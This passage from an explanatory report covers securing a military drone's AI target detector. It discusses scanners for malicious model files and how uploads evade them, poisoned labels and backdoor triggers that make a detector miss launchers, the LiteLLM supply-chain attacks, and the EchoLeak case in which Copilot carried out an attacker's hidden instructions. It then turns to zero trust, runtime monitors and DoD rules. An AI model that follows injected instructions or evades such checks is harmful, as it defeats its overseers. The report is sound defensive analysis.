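| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

The last column is unfair to the other scanners because the 41 uploads are the ones ModelShield found. When Ali and Case ran the other four scanners on 10,000 of the models, the scanners flagged 565, of which 8 were malicious. ModelShield had caught only 5 of those 8.

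The other scanners' detection rates still depended heavily on which files they were tested on. PickleScan caught 94% of the malicious test files but only 56% of the malicious uploads. One likely reason is that attackers can try their files on public scanners before uploading them. A buyer should therefore be wary of a detection rate that a scanner's developer measured on well-known samples.

Running the model can also miss malicious code. Of the 37 test files that ModelShield missed, 23 did nothing harmful when run; one, for example, only printed a message. Others needed Windows or a package that was not installed. A real attacker could write code that waits for a certain date or runs only on the drone's computer. The buyer is more likely to catch such code by running the detector on a spare copy of that computer and feeding it real footage. Loading the file is not enough, since 19 of the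 41 malicious uploads acted only when the model was in use. ModelShield took a median of 12 seconds per model, but an air force that buys a few detectors a year could watch each one for days.

Much simpler checks, such as looking at the file size, also help. One of the 41 uploads was supposedly a language model that needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its main file was only 10 kilobytes. The upload gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer, and people downloaded it 108 times in three days before ModelShield flagged it.

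Buyers also need to know what a scanner's result means. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), PickleScan labelled all the researchers' attack files "not a pickle", including one that was a pickle. Another of the attacks got past all but one of Hugging Face's scanners. Hugging Face displays the most severe result from all its scanners, and a buyer could likewise run several scanners and use the most severe result. Buyers should also reject any file that a scanner cannot finish checking, because ModelAudit froze on three of the 41 uploads and so missed them.

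None of these tools can show whether somebody trained the detector to miss certain launchers, because the detector can output a wrong label without using a suspicious function or making an unusual request to the operating system.

### Quarantine and testing

The air force may later want to retrain the detector with images from outside sources. The eight-country guidance advises keeping such data on isolated machines, scanning it for malware and signs of poisoning, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. Isolation can contain a malformed image that attacks the software opening it, but poisoned images are harder to deal with because somebody has to recognise them.

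Suppose, with invented figures, that a dishonest labeller has removed the launcher's box from 1% of 100,000 images. A reviewer who checks 300 images at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered image. If the labeller altered only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the reviewer would need to check about 3,000 images to restore it to 95%. Checking only images that contain launchers would be more efficient, but the reviewer cannot find these from the labels alone, because the altered images no longer have launcher labels.

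Before installation, the buyer can run the detector on its own withheld footage and compare the results with those of the previous version. The guidance warns that this comparison is invalid if somebody has tampered with the reference data. It also suggests training several models on different data and investigating when their outputs differ. Two detectors from unrelated suppliers might give different results for a launcher with a blue square on its roof, but only if the test footage includes such a launcher. Using several models costs more and, according to the guidance, may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

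### When a malicious release passes the checks

Signatures and provenance work only while the vendor controls its credentials and build pipeline. The two attacks on LiteLLM show how much protection remains when the vendor loses that control. The table assumes that the project publishes provenance and its builds are repeatable.

| Buyer's check | March release, uploaded directly to PyPI | October release, built by LiteLLM's own pipeline |
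|---|---|---|
| Compare the file with the hash on PyPI | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Confirm that LiteLLM's pipeline built it | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Rebuild it from the official source code | Rejects it | Probably rejects it |
| Install only versions approved earlier | Rejects it | Rejects it |

The last check works because it keeps out all new releases, even those that look genuine. But the buyer will eventually have to approve a new version, and should not do so on the basis of a signature alone.

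Defenders of signing reply that short-lived credentials make theft much less useful, and *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) credits Sigstore's temporary certificates with reducing long-term risk. This argument holds well for the March attack, which relied on long-lived credentials, but less well for the October attack, because the pipeline would have obtained fresh credentials for an attacker who could start and approve releases himself.

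Bills of materials have a similar limit, since a list of parts does not show that the parts are safe. Supporters value them mainly for speed. When LiteLLM announced that version 1.82.8 was malicious, an organisation with up-to-date software bills of materials (SBOMs) could have searched them for that version. Without SBOMs, if an air force had to inspect 400 systems by hand at two hours each, the search would take one person 20 weeks. CISA expects SBOMs to shorten the response significantly but gives no measurements. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) does little for security by itself and needs to feed into tools that track vulnerabilities.

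A fast search cannot undo a theft, and in October the attacker was testing stolen credentials within hours of the release. An SBOM may also leave out the relevant software, because it describes the finished product. It would probably not list Trivy, the scanner through which the March attackers reached LiteLLM, since Trivy ran only in the build pipeline. It would not list the packages on a developer's laptop either. The drone's buyer should therefore ask whether the vendor keeps an inventory of its build tools and developers' machines as well as of the detector.

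## What limits an intruder who is already inside?

A buyer who checks every delivery will still sometimes let an intruder in, as LiteLLM's signed but malicious October release showed. The damage then depends on what the intruder can reach from the first machine. Many older networks check people at the edge and trust whatever is inside, so an intruder who infects one laptop can reach everything else.

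*Zero trust* is a design in which every user, device and program must prove its identity and rights at each access. Plugging a laptop into the network on the base is not enough to give it access. As DefenseScoop explains, the approach assumes that adversaries have already compromised the network.

### A stolen maintenance laptop

Suppose a thief steals a technician's laptop, with a saved login, from the surveillance drone's base. If any machine on the ground network can contact any other, the thief may be able to use the laptop to reach the training footage, the stored model files and the targeting network.

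The National Academies chapter describes how to secure a network like this in stages. Engineers first map the data flows by listing every AI component, the data it relies on, and the people and programs that need to reach it. The access rules depend on this map. The engineers then divide the network into segments, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the next, and keep training and test data away from operational networks. Inside a data centre, access should depend on continuous checks of identity and rights, not on a network address or a reusable token alone.

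The table follows the thief's possible paths. Several of the steps apply the principle of least privilege.

| Path from the laptop | Step that closes it | What the thief might still try |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop → training server → altered labels → next detector | Keep training data on a separate network | Infect a disk that technicians carry between the networks |
| Laptop → model store → altered file → every drone | Let the laptop read approved releases but not change them | Copy the detector |
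| Laptop → model store → copy of the detector | Encrypt the file and keep the key in the drone | Extract the key from a captured drone |
| Laptop → targeting network → false boxes | Accept boxes only from services that prove their identity | Break into one of those services |
| Laptop → running detector → thousands of queries | Limit each user's queries, and allow the laptop none | Query slowly through other accounts |
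| Laptop → maintenance port → altered detector on one drone | Install only software that the air force has signed | Install an older signed version with known flaws |

Access logs show which drones the laptop connected to, so the crew knows which ones to inspect, but they don't close any of these paths. Short-lived logins also help. A thief who also has the technician's card and PIN can use the network as the technician until somebody reports the theft or the login expires. A login that lasts one eight-hour shift gives him far less time than one that lasts 90 days.

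### Does zero trust cover the whole attack surface?

In Recommendation 5-2, the committee said the Department of the Air Force should apply DoD's Zero Trust Strategy to all its AI-enabled systems. It argued that zero trust, properly applied throughout a system's life, "covers much, if not all, of the AI attack surface". Its reasoning was that training and test data need the same protection as the models, and that authenticating sensors and other inputs largely deals with attacks on the deployed system.

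"Much" is easy to defend, because zero trust restricts the use of stolen credentials and movement between machines, both of which are common in intrusions. "All" conflicts with the committee's own definition of an attack surface, which includes an authenticated camera that an enemy can fool with a decoy. The committee also acknowledged that zero trust may not apply outside the system's boundary, for example to open data used for training.

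Authenticated suppliers are another exception, since LiteLLM's October release did come from LiteLLM. Segmentation would still have limited the damage, because malware can steal much less from a machine that has no route to the internet and no access to the model store.

An AI agent with valid access rights can also carry out an attacker's instructions, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Checking Copilot's identity more often would not have helped, because Copilot would have passed every check.

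The committee's claim is therefore reasonable for attacks that require unauthorised access, but too strong for other attacks. The committee gave no measurements to support it.

### How far DoD has got

According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2022 to require DoD to develop a zero trust strategy for its networks, including operational technology and weapon systems. *Operational technology* (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as power grids. DoD published its strategy in 2022, but the committee noted a year later that DoD was implementing it only on enterprise systems, the general-purpose networks that run its everyday business.

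In July 2025 DoD (now also called the Department of War) ordered its components to reach at least the "target level" of zero trust on all classified and unclassified systems, including operational technology. Its *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* defines this level as the minimum needed to manage the risks from currently known threats. The "advanced level" adds defences that adapt to new threats. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025) gives these dates for unclassified and secret systems.

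| Systems | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2032 |
| Operational technology | Fiscal 2030 (notional) | Fiscal 2033 (notional) |

The OT guidance sets no firm deadline, as Easley points out. It also stops at the boundary of a weapon system, so it covers the power supply to a weapon but not the weapon's internal targeting. DoD promised separate guidance for weapons and also planned to cover them in a second version of its strategy. Officials first expected that version by January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and later around March, according to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*. There seems to have been no public release by early December.

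The 2025 DoD guide to AI cybersecurity does not fill the gap, because it leaves zero trust for AI systems out of scope on the grounds that zero trust protects data with or without AI. That is true of a stored model file, but it leaves the drone's engineers without guidance on how to treat footage collected over enemy territory or what rights to give an AI agent. A detector inside a military drone could therefore fall outside both documents.

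Public figures on progress are old. *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (Lopez, 2025) reported that 58 DoD components had completed 14% of the target-level activities by February 2025, about 27 months after DoD published the strategy. They had 31 months left to complete the other 86%, so they would have to work about five times as fast as before. The comparison is a little unfair, because planning and buying come before most of the results. But in September 2025 Randy Resnick, a senior DoD zero trust official, told Defense One (2025) that components would need all the remaining time.

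Some basic pieces of the zero-trust design were still missing in late 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of DoD's networks, was looking for a company to build a prototype system for managing identities and credentials. The agency described such a system as "the critical first layer" of the design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*).

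Progress on equipment is at an earlier stage. In April, CISA (2026) published a guide to zero trust for OT with DoD and other departments. In December, the Defense Logistics Agency was still piloting zero trust on heating and air-conditioning systems, and its research director said the pilot was going well, according to Federal News Network's *DLA bringing power of R&D to zero trust challenges* (2026). Bernstein (2026) reports in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that DoD leaders were also working to secure old hardware.

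### The Cloud One breach

Cloud One is the Air Force's main cloud platform, and the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition* describes it as ready for zero trust compliance. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, Reuters, November 2026) reports a breach that could endanger tactical, personnel and logistics data.

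One source cited in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) said the intruders used a software vulnerability to reach the *control plane*, the part of a cloud platform that manages the rest. Contractors reportedly discovered the breach while patching a vulnerability. DoD has not confirmed the attack.

If the account is right, the intruders used an ordinary software flaw to enter the part of the platform that administrators use to control the rest. Someone with enough rights there may be able to change the rules that keep segments apart. The drone's owner could keep the key that signs new detectors on a separate system, so that an intruder who controlled the cloud platform still could not approve an altered detector.

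John Kindervag, who devised the zero trust model, told Bernstein that when a system described as zero trust fails, the cause is "a policy failure in some part of the process". He was not referring specifically to Cloud One. By that reasoning, no breach could count against zero trust, because every breach would be blamed on someone applying it badly. A buyer needs to know how often real organisations apply it well enough to stop intruders, and one unconfirmed breach is not enough evidence to judge that.

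### Monitors, fallback modes and human checks

Access controls do not show when a detector has mislabelled a launcher as a lorry. A *runtime monitor* like the one the committee proposed can compare the detector's output with limits engineers set in advance and take over when the output crosses them. On the drone, it might raise an alarm if an object labelled as a lorry appeared to travel at 400 kilometres an hour, if detections suddenly stopped over a busy road, or if the colour and thermal cameras disagreed.

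Monitors work best when they enforce a physical limit. Since 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16s with a system that compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if a crash is imminent, which has saved several pilots. Monitors have no equally clear rule for telling a launcher from a lorry, so a plausible but wrong label may pass every check.

After an alarm, the system needs a *fallback mode*, a simpler way to keep working. The drone could send video without boxes, return to the last approved detector, or stop passing coordinates to the targeting network until a person has checked them. Returning to an older detector conflicts slightly with blocking old software at the maintenance port, so the air force would need a short list of older versions it still trusts. An enemy who learns how to trigger the alarm could use it to switch off the AI, so crews should practise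 working without the AI.

There seem to be no public detection or false alarm rates for monitors on fielded military AI. In laboratory tests in 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten published methods of detecting adversarial inputs they tested, using attacks designed for the purpose. The committee said researchers are still studying whether monitoring is feasible. It also warned that guardrails can make a model less accurate, citing OpenAI's data on how well GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy before and after further training. But that training changed the model itself, so the data are weak evidence about a separate monitor that leaves the model unchanged.

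A crew may switch the monitor off if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor checks the detector once a minute during 20-hour flights and that an enemy attacks the detector on one flight in 500.

| False alarms per check | False alarms per flight | False alarms for each attacked flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | About 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.12 | About 60 |

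With 12 false alarms a flight, operators would probably learn to ignore the monitor, like the crew in GAO's report whose warning light was always red. Most of the better monitor's alarms would also be false, but a crew that saw one alarm every eight flights might still investigate each one.

A person can also check the detector's results before anyone acts on them. This catches false detections better than missed ones. An operator who has to confirm each reported launcher in the raw video may notice that it is really a lorry, but is never prompted to look for a launcher that the detector missed. Having someone regularly review random stretches of video without the detector's boxes would help, although it would use some of the labour that the detector was meant to save.

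### What the controls cost

Extra checks take time. At 30 frames a second, the drone has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If each frame needed authorisation from a distant server, and the round trip took 20 milliseconds (an invented figure), the check would take 60% of that time. A better design would verify the camera when the connection opens, then attach a short cryptographic code to each frame that the drone can check itself. The processing overhead of monitors is harder to reduce. A second detector as large as the first, running on the same small processor, could roughly halve the number of frames the drone can analyse.

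Links also fail, especially when an enemy jams them. A drone that cannot reach the identity server has to keep working without new permission or shut down parts of itself in flight. The air force could give it credentials that last for one mission. If the enemy captured the drone, the ground network could reject those credentials as soon as somebody reported the loss, but the drone's own components might keep accepting them until they expired.

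The OT guidance addresses a similar problem on the ground, where stopping a process can be more dangerous than leaving it exposed. It lets owners leave out a target-level activity that does not suit a system if they document the reason. It also warns that isolating a system can give a false sense of security, because people still carry in data and connect temporary devices such as the maintenance laptop. The guidance acknowledges that its cybersecurity controls may not stop an adversary with physical access, so physical security, such as a locked hangar, is still necessary.

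Zero trust is also difficult to operate. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the head of DISA, said in November 2026 that expecting a combatant command to manage a zero trust network without training was "a dream". *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanton wants AI agents to carry out cyber defence because people cannot keep pace with attackers who use AI. But agents need access to the network they defend, and an Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) worried that vulnerable agents would increase the attack surface.

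Keeping training data apart from operational networks protects both, but it slows retraining, which is the drawback most specific to AI. Footage of a new kind of camouflage takes longer to reach the developers, and the improved detector takes longer to come back. Suppose 20 launchers a day pass under the drones, and new paint raises the detector's miss rate from 10% to 40%. The drones would then miss six more launchers each day. If separation meant an update took two weeks instead of one day, they would miss another 78 over the 13 extra days.

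The committee warned that rapid retraining on operational data gives an adversary more chance to shift the model in his favour. The enemy controls part of what the drones film and could, for example, set out decoys. The air force could reduce the delay without fully connecting the networks. It could send footage to the developers through a one-way link and accept a new detector only after it passes tests and someone signs it.

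Stanton describes an arrangement for data that might also work for models. A commander may accept the risk of using unchecked data within his own area, but the data must pass a security check before it enters the wider secret network. Similarly, one unit could try a quickly retrained detector on its own drones while the rest of the force waited for fuller tests. If enemy decoys had misled the new detector, the mistake would affect only that unit.

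## What do defence contracts and authorisations require?

Before a US military system may start operating, an *authorising official* must accept the cyber risk that remains after checks and controls. This decision is called an *authorisation to operate*. Contracts take effect earlier, when the buyer decides what a supplier must build, disclose and protect. By late 2026, DoD had guidance on authorising AI, but it had not published the security framework that Congress wanted in AI suppliers' contracts.

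### How DoD approves an AI system

Most DoD systems go through the department's Risk Management Framework. Engineers judge how much harm a breach would do, choose security controls to match, test them and send the evidence to the authorising official. DoD's July 2025 guide divides an AI-enabled system into two parts. The infrastructure layer goes through the whole process and needs an authorisation to operate. The model gets no authorisation of its own but goes through a shorter process called "Assess Only", and the results go into the infrastructure layer's file.

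For the surveillance drone, approval might go as follows.

1. Engineers take the drone's computer, operating system and data links through the full framework.
2. The AI team scans the detector and its code for known flaws, checks that nobody has altered the files, and reviews the suppliers.
3. If the scans find serious flaws in the software around the detector, administrators fix them. Data scientists then test the detector again, because the fixes may have affected it.
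4. The team adds its evidence to the drone's file, including where the detector came from, how the vendor trained it and what the cyber tests found.
5. A security assessor reviews the file, and the authorising official decides.

If nobody can fix a serious flaw in time, the official can refuse to authorise the drone, or can approve it and record the flaw in a plan for later repair. A system that has skipped steps or lacks evidence can get only a limited authorisation with conditions. The drone also needs a written agreement with the targeting network's owner about how the two systems interact, partly so that the network's defenders don't mistake the AI's activity for an attack.

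When the vendor delivers a better detector, the drone usually needs no new authorisation. The cybersecurity team still has to assess the detector, and the authorising official can require a new decision if the risk has changed.

The guide is mostly advice. It does not apply retroactively to systems in operation, although it recommends that their owners use it during upgrades and annual reviews. The rule that every system needs an authorisation comes from an older DoD instruction and is binding.

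### Strengths and risks of assessing the model separately

Assessing the model separately saves time. Suppose a full authorisation takes nine months and the vendor improves the detector every three months. If each version needed a full authorisation, the vendor would have released three more by the time the official approved the first. Separate assessment also makes technical sense, because a model file depends on the computer running it for access control, encryption and logs.

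Another unit can reuse the evidence instead of repeating the tests if it meets the security needs of the new use. A detector that passed its tests as an aid to analysts may need much more testing before a unit connects it to a weapon.

A backdoor is the hardest problem for this process. Under the guide, authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decision. A detector that misses launchers with a blue square on the roof has both a security problem and a performance problem. The cybersecurity team may find nothing wrong with the file and the performance testers may record good scores, so the official receives two favourable results for a sabotaged model. Someone needs to be explicitly responsible for checking the model's behaviour for sabotage.

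The guide also offers "no one-size-fits-all answer" on how much evidence is enough, and it does not define the change in risk that should trigger a new authorisation. If a headquarters replaces the language model in its assistant and lets the new one send messages, an attacker who hides instructions in a document can do more harm, even though the server is the same. An authorising official could list in advance the changes that require a new decision, such as a new vendor, a new source of training data or a new permission.

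Small additions can also accumulate. The first prototype of the Army's NGC2 command network hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed, according to the leaked memo of September 2025. This is evidence of a failure to carry out assessments, which DoD's guide does require for models. But when a system's owner can add components without reopening the main authorisation decision, the official who made it may not notice that an assessment is missing.

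### The White House memo behind the SBOM request

DoD's guide calls for an SBOM as part of each model's evidence, citing M-22-18, a White House memo from 2022. Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, rescinded that memo on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the 2022 memo's accounting processes "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it neglected insecure hardware.

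Agencies still have to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each now decides what assurance it wants from suppliers. An agency may contractually require a supplier to provide a current software bill of materials (SBOM) on request. For a cloud service, Vought advises agencies to ask for an SBOM of the running environment.

The practical effect on SBOMs is fairly small, because M-22-18 also let each agency decide whether to require them. The larger change is that agencies may now choose whether to use a form they previously had to collect, on which software producers attested that they had followed secure development practices. Morrison Foerster's *OMB relaxes federal contractor software attestation requirements* (2026) warns that an ad hoc approach will probably create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

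Vought's approach lets an agency require more of a targeting tool than of room-booking software, but it also lets a busy contracting office require very little. An air force that wants an SBOM for its detector should require it in the contract, since the vendor has little reason to volunteer one after the sale.

### DoD's newer rules

In September 2025, two months after the guide appeared, DoD announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It is meant to replace the older framework's checklists and manual reviews with more automated and continuous checks. Its five phases are design, build, test, onboarding and operations. The tailoring guide describes the older framework, so the drone's team has to work out how the guide's steps fit these phases.

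Continuous checks suit AI in one respect, because a vendor may change a model several times a year. But automated checks cover only what engineers know how to measure. A program can confirm every hour that the detector's hash matches the approved one, but the hash will also match if the approved detector has a backdoor.

DoD's software instruction 8430.01, dated September 2026, includes a record of models and datasets. If a supplier discovered a poisoned dataset, such a record could help DoD find the systems whose models were trained on it. As with an AIBOM, though, DoD would have to trust what vendors write in the record.

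### The defence act for fiscal 2026

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in it, many meant to speed up AI adoption. Two sections deal mainly with the security of military AI, and a third sets up a team to assess models.

| Section | What DoD has to do | Deadline |
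|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on how well its current practices work | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Update Congress on the security framework for AI that DoD buys | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Complete that framework and put its requirements into contracts | None |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess and oversee AI models | June 2026 |
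| 1533 | Complete a department-wide framework for assessing models | June 2027 |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a policy for AI systems, applications and models used in national defence. The policy must address attacks through model files that run code, altered models, prompt injection, model extraction and supply-chain attacks, among others. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A report to Congress must cover the risks of AI software that staff use without authorisation, which an approval process cannot catch because nobody submits the software.

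*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a contract or other agreement with DoD. It requires DoD to write a framework of security practices, then change its contract rules so that these companies must follow it. The protected material includes source code, model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a model.

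That definition covers the drone's AI vendor and a cloud company with a DoD contract. It does not directly cover a labelling firm that works only for the vendor or the volunteers who maintain an open-source library. DoD could require the vendor to pass the requirements on to the labelling firm. It has no contract through which to bind the volunteers, so the vendor would have to check their code.

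Section 1513 directs DoD to prioritise the most capable AI systems that may interest attackers most. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's name for its most sensitive networks. The section also makes security proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do, which could conflict with prioritising the most capable systems. The drone's detector is a small model that does one task, but an altered copy could hide launchers from a whole fleet. If DoD ranked systems mainly by general ability, it might protect an AI office assistant better than the detector.

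WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* describes section 1533, which requires a new team to write standards for models' performance, testing, security and ethical use. Assessing security and performance together could help with backdoors. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cautions that the framework may focus less on safety than the law's wording suggests. It says Congress and the Pentagon agree more on cybersecurity, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely.

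There seems to be no public record of whether DoD met the June and August deadlines, and no published text of the policy or the report. This is only weak evidence that DoD missed the deadlines, because the report and the update go to congressional committees and DoD may restrict access to its policy. Either way, suppliers cannot prepare for requirements they have not seen.

The contract rules could take years. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that DoD's certification scheme for contractors began with the fiscal 2020 defence act and reached its final form only in autumn 2025. If the AI framework took as long, suppliers would have to follow it from about the end of 2031.

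### A ban based on origin

Section 1532 bars DoD from using or buying AI from companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and names the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer. According to WilmerHale, contractors may not use these systems either. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for research and evaluation or for national security work such as counterterrorism.

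The case for such a ban is that tests cannot reliably find a backdoor, so a buyer has to consider who could have planted one. A state at odds with the US could pressure a company under its control. But a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to how well it protects its build pipeline, and intruders can compromise an American company too. The ban also rules out some of the open-weight models that a force could run on a closed network, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, although losing them matters less because they resist prompt injection poorly.

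The ban may be difficult to enforce, because a vendor could train a banned model further, sell it under a new name and leave the original model out of the AIBOM. An air force could at least make a false AIBOM a breach of contract.

### The pause in checking contractors

Congress told DoD to build the section 1513 framework on existing frameworks where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). DoD uses CMMC to check that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. Phase one of CMMC lets DoD require contractors to assess themselves. Phase two would have required many of them to pass an assessment by an independent company from 10 November 2026.

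DoD suspended phase two of CMMC in July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the rules would drive many businesses out of defence work. One estimate put the cost of compliance for small businesses at more than $7 billion. Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026) reports that DoD also cited a shortage of assessors. The shortage could have kept a small company with good security from winning contracts, because it might not have found anyone to certify it in time.

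Contractors still have to protect controlled information, and DoD can still require self-assessments (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). DoD also plans to do some assessments itself, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). An existing contract clause requires contractors to report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects controlled information.

A task force was due to review the whole scheme within 60 days. Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, said in September that it had received over 1,100 responses and that more than half supported the pause and some reform. The respondents chose to reply, and many would have paid for the assessments, so their support is weak evidence about whether the pause is good for security. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined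 several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

Davies also argued that CMMC checked a company's security only at a single point in time and ignored the computers that run production lines. Harper reports that the assessment companies asked how anyone would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that DoD probably stopped the programme partly because businesses were struggling to meet standards that already applied to them.

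If that is right, the pause keeps suppliers in the market and leaves known weaknesses in place. Self-assessment has some value because a company that knowingly gives a false one risks legal penalties. It works less well when a company misunderstands its own network and honestly reports a control that doesn't work.

Even a full CMMC would have left a large gap for AI. Its second level is based on NIST SP 800-171, which is meant to protect the confidentiality of information. Those controls would help stop an intruder from copying the detector from the vendor's server, and many would also make the detector harder to alter. But an assessor would not check whether the vendor signs its models or isolates its build pipeline. DoD could fill this gap by adding such checks under Section 1513, with or without phase two.

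### The defence act for fiscal 2027

The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was still a bill in early December 2026. By mid-October, the House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both versions partly as attempts by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

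The House Armed Services Committee released a final text of the FY2027 NDAA on 8 December, but Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the two chambers still seemed to be taking different approaches. The Senate wanted to combine the act with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a section on modernising weapon platforms and hardening them against cyber attack. Another section sets up a pilot programme for automated tools that manage the security of data in AI systems. Such tools typically find where sensitive data is stored and who can reach it, which could help the drone's owner discover a forgotten copy of the training footage. Because it is a pilot, the programme would not require every system to use them.

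An earlier draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a DoD programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This programme could provide some of the evidence missing from public incident records, especially if it covered failures whose cause was unknown at first. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill in October, but it will impose no duties on DoD or its suppliers unless Congress passes it.

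### The British approach

In 2023, the UK Ministry of Defence moved away from one-off approval, in which an accreditor examined a system and decided whether its security was good enough. Under the ministry's Secure by Design policy, the people in charge of a programme own its cyber risk from the first design until disposal, and no accreditor gives final approval. The policy's seven principles include managing the supply chain and continuing security work throughout a system's life.

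This gives responsibility to people who can still change the design, whereas an accreditor who finds a flaw at the end may have to choose between a long delay and a bad compromise. But they must also deliver on time and within budget, which gives them a reason to accept too much risk. The American system gives the decision to a separate official, such as the one who wrote the critical memo on NGC2.

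Britain has also kept more independent checks on suppliers. The ministry gives each contract a cyber risk level, and the supplier must meet the controls for that level and pass suitable requirements on to subcontractors. Suppliers have mostly assessed themselves by questionnaire, but in 2025 the ministry and IASME, a certification company, launched a scheme in which independent assessors certify defence suppliers at four levels. DoD paused its own move towards independent assessment in 2026.

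JSP 936, a separate British directive from November 2024, sets rules for developing and using AI in defence. There seem to be no published figures on how often intruders succeed under the British and American arrangements, so the comparison cannot show which is safer.

### Speed against assurance

People who want faster approval argue for it on security as well as military grounds. If each change needs months of review, known flaws stay unfixed in the meantime, and a drone keeps flying with a detector that the enemy has learned to fool. Heavy requirements also favour large contractors with compliance departments, although a small company may have a better detector.

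However, haste removes the checks that catch an intruder. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes faster, and in the same week an attacker used its pipeline to release malware. Some mistakes are also irreversible, since nobody can take back a stolen model.

Congress told DoD to weigh the security benefits against the effect of slowing AI down when writing the section 1513 requirements. Other sections of the same act differ in whether they favour speed or security. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for authorising officials who review cloud services, while section 1507 stops DoD from eliminating certain cyber red teams unless it first gives Congress a certification.

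A deadline helps if files sit unread, but it does not increase the number of assessors. Suppose an office has five assessors and each file takes one of them four weeks. The office can review 65 files a year. If 100 arrive and all must meet the deadline, the office must either hire more staff or cut the average review to about two and a half weeks and decide which files deserve less attention.

That choice should depend on how far a mistake could spread and whether the force could undo it. If the same vendor retrains a detector on approved footage, the new version could go through a short assessment and a trial on a few drones. A model from a new supplier, or one that gains permission to change the targeting network, should wait for a full review even if the software around it is already authorised.

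## How is a fielded AI system kept secure through years of service?

An authorising official approves the surveillance drone on evidence about its software, detector and connections at the time, but the drone may then fly for twenty years. Over those years, people find flaws in software libraries that once looked safe, suppliers stop issuing fixes, and new data links give outsiders a route to parts they could not reach before. *Sustainment* is the work of keeping a fielded system working, supplied, patched and updated until it is retired.

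The detector can also get worse without anyone altering it. The National Academies chapter lists dirt on a sensor and gradual changes in the landscape as causes, and warns that models cannot reliably identify inputs that are unlike their training data. Retraining can restore the detector's performance, but it also gives an enemy another chance to influence what it learns.

### The surge of 2026

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. The website CVE.ICU counted 97,664, twice its total for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. A revised mid-year forecast, described in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), was for only about 66,000.

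Attackers use a small fraction of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers began exploiting in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. Attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after its publication, so this ratio is not the chance that they will exploit a given new flaw. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023. It fell in the latest half-year because the number of CVEs rose by 45%, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%.

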